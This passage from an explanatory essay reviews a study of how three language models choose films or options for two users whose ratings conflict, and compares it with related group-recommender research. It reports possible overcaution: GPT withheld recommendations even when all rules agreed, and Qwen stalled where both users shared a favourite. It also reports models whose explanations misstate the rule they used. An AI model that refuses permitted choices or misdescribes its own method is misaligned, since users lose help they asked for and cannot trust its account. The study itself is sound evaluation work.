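Du built 1,000 profiles from random whole numbers between 0 and 10, and another 1,000 from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, by pairing people who had rated the same five films. In 600 of each 1,000, the sum and minimum rules gave different winners.

Each model saw every profile under three instructions, for a total of 18,000 answers. In the first, the user only asked for a recommendation. In the second, the user kept the choice of rule, telling the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and to consult the user if different reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the third, the user delegated that choice, letting the model pick a reasonable way to combine the preferences and asking for a brief explanation.

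A model counted as committing if it endorsed one option before being given anything more. An automated judge coded the answers without being told which model wrote them. In a check of 270 answers, it matched human coding at least 98.5% of the time on the main measures.

| Share of answers that committed to one option | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules conflict, nothing said about the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
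| Rules conflict, user keeps the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules conflict, user delegates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Users share a favourite, user keeps the choice | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Rules agree but favourites differ, user keeps the choice | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

The 0.08% is a single answer out of 1,200. In nearly all the other conflict cases where the user kept the choice, the models explained which option each approach would pick and asked which approach to use. So these models can recognise a conflict between rules. There is much less reason to think they would raise it unprompted, because the instruction told them to consult the user in exactly these cases, and without it they nearly always made a recommendation instead.

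By the agreement test, a model can recommend C for the sample profile, since the pair doesn't determinately prefer anything else, but it would be wrong to say that the pair prefers C. Without instructions on which rule to use, GPT recommended C as the way to maximise the total joint preference, so the asker could at least see which rule it had used and object to it.

Asking the user also has a problem, because only one of the two people is in the conversation. The asker rates D at 4 and C at 1, while the other person rates D at 4 and C at 9. Once the model explains that the minimum rule gives D and the sum gives C, the asker can choose the rule that gives the option they prefer, as Malkevitch's 55 voters would if they had to vote on voting rules.

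In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich proposes that each member name the procedure he or she thinks is right, and that the group take the option that the most members' procedures produce. If the asker names the minimum rule and the other user names the product, both procedures produce D, so the pair can settle on D without agreeing about the rule. If the other user names the sum instead, C and D tie with one procedure each. Dietrich accepts that people may name whichever procedure helps their favourite option.

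### What the models did with the choice

Delegating the decision made every model commit, but the models didn't all choose the same options. For the sample profile, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D. The table shows the share of committed answers in the conflict cases that matched the sum rule's winner. Almost all the others matched the minimum rule's winner.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
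|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, nothing said | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, nothing said | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Two people who let the model pick the rule are therefore partly choosing a rule when they choose a model, probably without knowing it. When the instruction left the rule to the model, Claude and Qwen chose the sum rule's winner more often in both experiments. GPT chose it less often with random ratings and showed no reliable difference with film ratings. Only that instruction asked for an explanation, so the permission to choose may not have caused these shifts. GPT's fall from 95.5% to 55.6% between the two kinds of ratings is also hard to interpret, because the film ratings differ from the random ones in scale as well as source.

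Du told each model to apply each rule to 250 of the conflict profiles, and all 1,500 answers were correct, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences.

Some individual choices are due to chance. When Du repeated the same prompt, the outcome changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. Presenting the options as restaurants or trips raised GPT's figure to about 15% and made little difference to Claude's. Du therefore warns against treating the percentages as a model's settled policy.

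### When the rules agree and the users don't

The last row of the commitment table matters most for the agreement test. In these control profiles, the users had different favourites, but the sum and minimum rules picked the same option. Suppose two people are choosing between two films, and they rate the first 6 and 7 and the second 10 and 1. The first film wins on the sum, 13 to 11, and on the minimum, 6 to 1. If those are the only admissible rules, the pair has a determinate favourite, and the model has no reason to ask a question instead of committing to that film. GPT didn't commit in 99% of such cases.

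Adding the product rule wouldn't excuse GPT. With two users, if *s* is the sum of an option's ratings and *m* is the lower one, then

> product = *m*(*s* − *m*).

This product increases with *s*. It also increases with *m* as long as *m* is at most half of *s*, which always holds because the lower of two numbers is never more than half their sum. So an option that leads on both the sum and the minimum also leads on the product.

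The maximum rule can still give a different result, since it picks the film with ratings of 10 and 1. Rules that use only rankings are a bigger problem. Plurality ties the users' two favourites with one first place each. No option can be a Condorcet winner, because at least one user always prefers their own favourite to it, and a vote of one to one is a tie. If plurality or head-to-head majority is admissible, winner agreement fails in all of these profiles. In that case, GPT was right to withhold recommendations, and Claude made too many.

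GPT's caution was defensible under this instruction, though it would be tiresome in an assistant that people used every day. Plurality is a poor rule for two people because it ties whenever their favourites differ, which is a fair reason to leave it off the list. A tie is also arguably no objection to the sum rule's winner. But the instruction referred to "different reasonable approaches" without naming any, and it also ruled out trading off the users' preferences. Recommending the film rated 6 and 7 to someone who gave the other film a 10 is arguably such a trade-off. Asking takes one message, while choosing a film may take away a decision the user had reserved.

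GPT's results also fit a simpler policy of committing only when both users have the same favourite. That policy would respond to disagreement between voters, not the disagreement between rules that the agreement test depends on. Claude's 65.3% could come from sensitivity to the rules or from inconsistency. Sorting the control profiles by whether the maximum rule also agrees would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that responds to rule disagreement should commit more often when that rule agrees.

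Qwen failed to commit in 17.2% of the cases where both users had the same favourite. This is harder to defend, because any rule that satisfies unanimity picks that option.

### Language models as group recommenders

People don't agree on a rule for such choices either. Masthoff asked 39 students to choose video clips for three imaginary viewers. Seven followed the sum rule exactly and five followed Least Misery. Another five added up the ratings but left out clips that any viewer rated too low. Ten students at least once chose a clip when another was at least as good for every viewer and better for one. There is no human consensus here that would show Claude's or GPT's choices to be mistaken.

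The perfect arithmetic in Du's study involved only ten ratings at a time. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, asked four smaller models to apply a named rule to ratings from groups of up to eight people, with up to 50 options. Overall accuracy ranged from 56% to 83%. The best model, Phi-4, was almost perfect with up to 80 ratings but fell to 57% when there were 50 options. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 85%. Listing the ratings by person instead of by option made its accuracy much worse.

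A model's account of its own method may not be reliable when nobody has told it which rule to use. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, found that three of four small models made recommendations closest to the sum rule's, while Gemma 3's were generally closer to the maximum rule's. The models' explanations often mentioned averaging, but also diversity, similarity between users, or popularity, without defining the last. With 25 options, 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations relied on this undefined popularity. Asking a model to explain its choice, as the delegating users did, is therefore a weak check on which rule it used.

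A model can also choose the rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained one on people's judgments of group recommendations. For each group, the model predicted how people would judge the results of six rules, and the system used the rule with the best predicted judgment. In a study with 284 people, the system's restaurant choices scored 0.82 for fairness on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.61 for the best fixed rule. The overall differences in fairness between methods weren't statistically significant, but the system did clearly better than the sum rule in groups split into two camps.

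This approach selects a rule by expected approval, whereas *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* selects one by consistency. Outsiders judged the recommendations for fictional groups, so their approval can't show what those groups' members preferred or whether the members would have let the system choose.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with several users at once, under fixed rules about whose instructions prevail and who may see what. They note that this tests compliance with those rules, not the general problem of combining preferences.

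GPT-5.6 Sol was cautious there too. It scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting confidential information but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to it, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. This pattern resembles the control results, but guarding a salary database is a different task from choosing a film, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### What a fuller test would need

Du's models answered in a single turn, so their results may look better than they would in a longer conversation. In the confidentiality test by Yang and colleagues, Claude's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, as simulated users kept asking. A model that at first hands the choice of rule back to the users might likewise give in when one of them argues for a favourite rule. A longer test could bring both users into the conversation and let them disagree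 about the rule.

Groups of more than two would allow real majorities, but agreement between the sum and minimum rules would then be a poorer guide to the results of other rules. With four users, an option rated 3, 3, 3 and 10 beats one rated 2, 5, 5 and 6 on both the sum and the minimum, but loses on the product by 270 to 300. Profiles on which many rules agree would measure overcaution more clearly than the present control does.

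People seldom state their preferences as numbers, and one person's 7 may be another's 9. Du treats the scales as comparable and acknowledges that the film ratings weren't made for a joint decision. A test could use rankings or ordinary descriptions instead of numerical ratings.

It could also ask for suggestions without supplying a list, whereas Du always gave the models five options. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom proposed the most equal division of goods when they had to devise one themselves, but consistently preferred it when choosing from a menu.

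A single researcher designed the profiles, prompts and coding scheme, so it would be useful for another team to write its own. That team could specify only who chooses the rule, without hinting at when to consult the user. For each profile, it could also ask separately which option the pair should take and which option the pair prefers. For the sample profile, a model that followed the agreement test could answer C to the first question if the users had delegated the choice, but it would have to say that the second has no answer.
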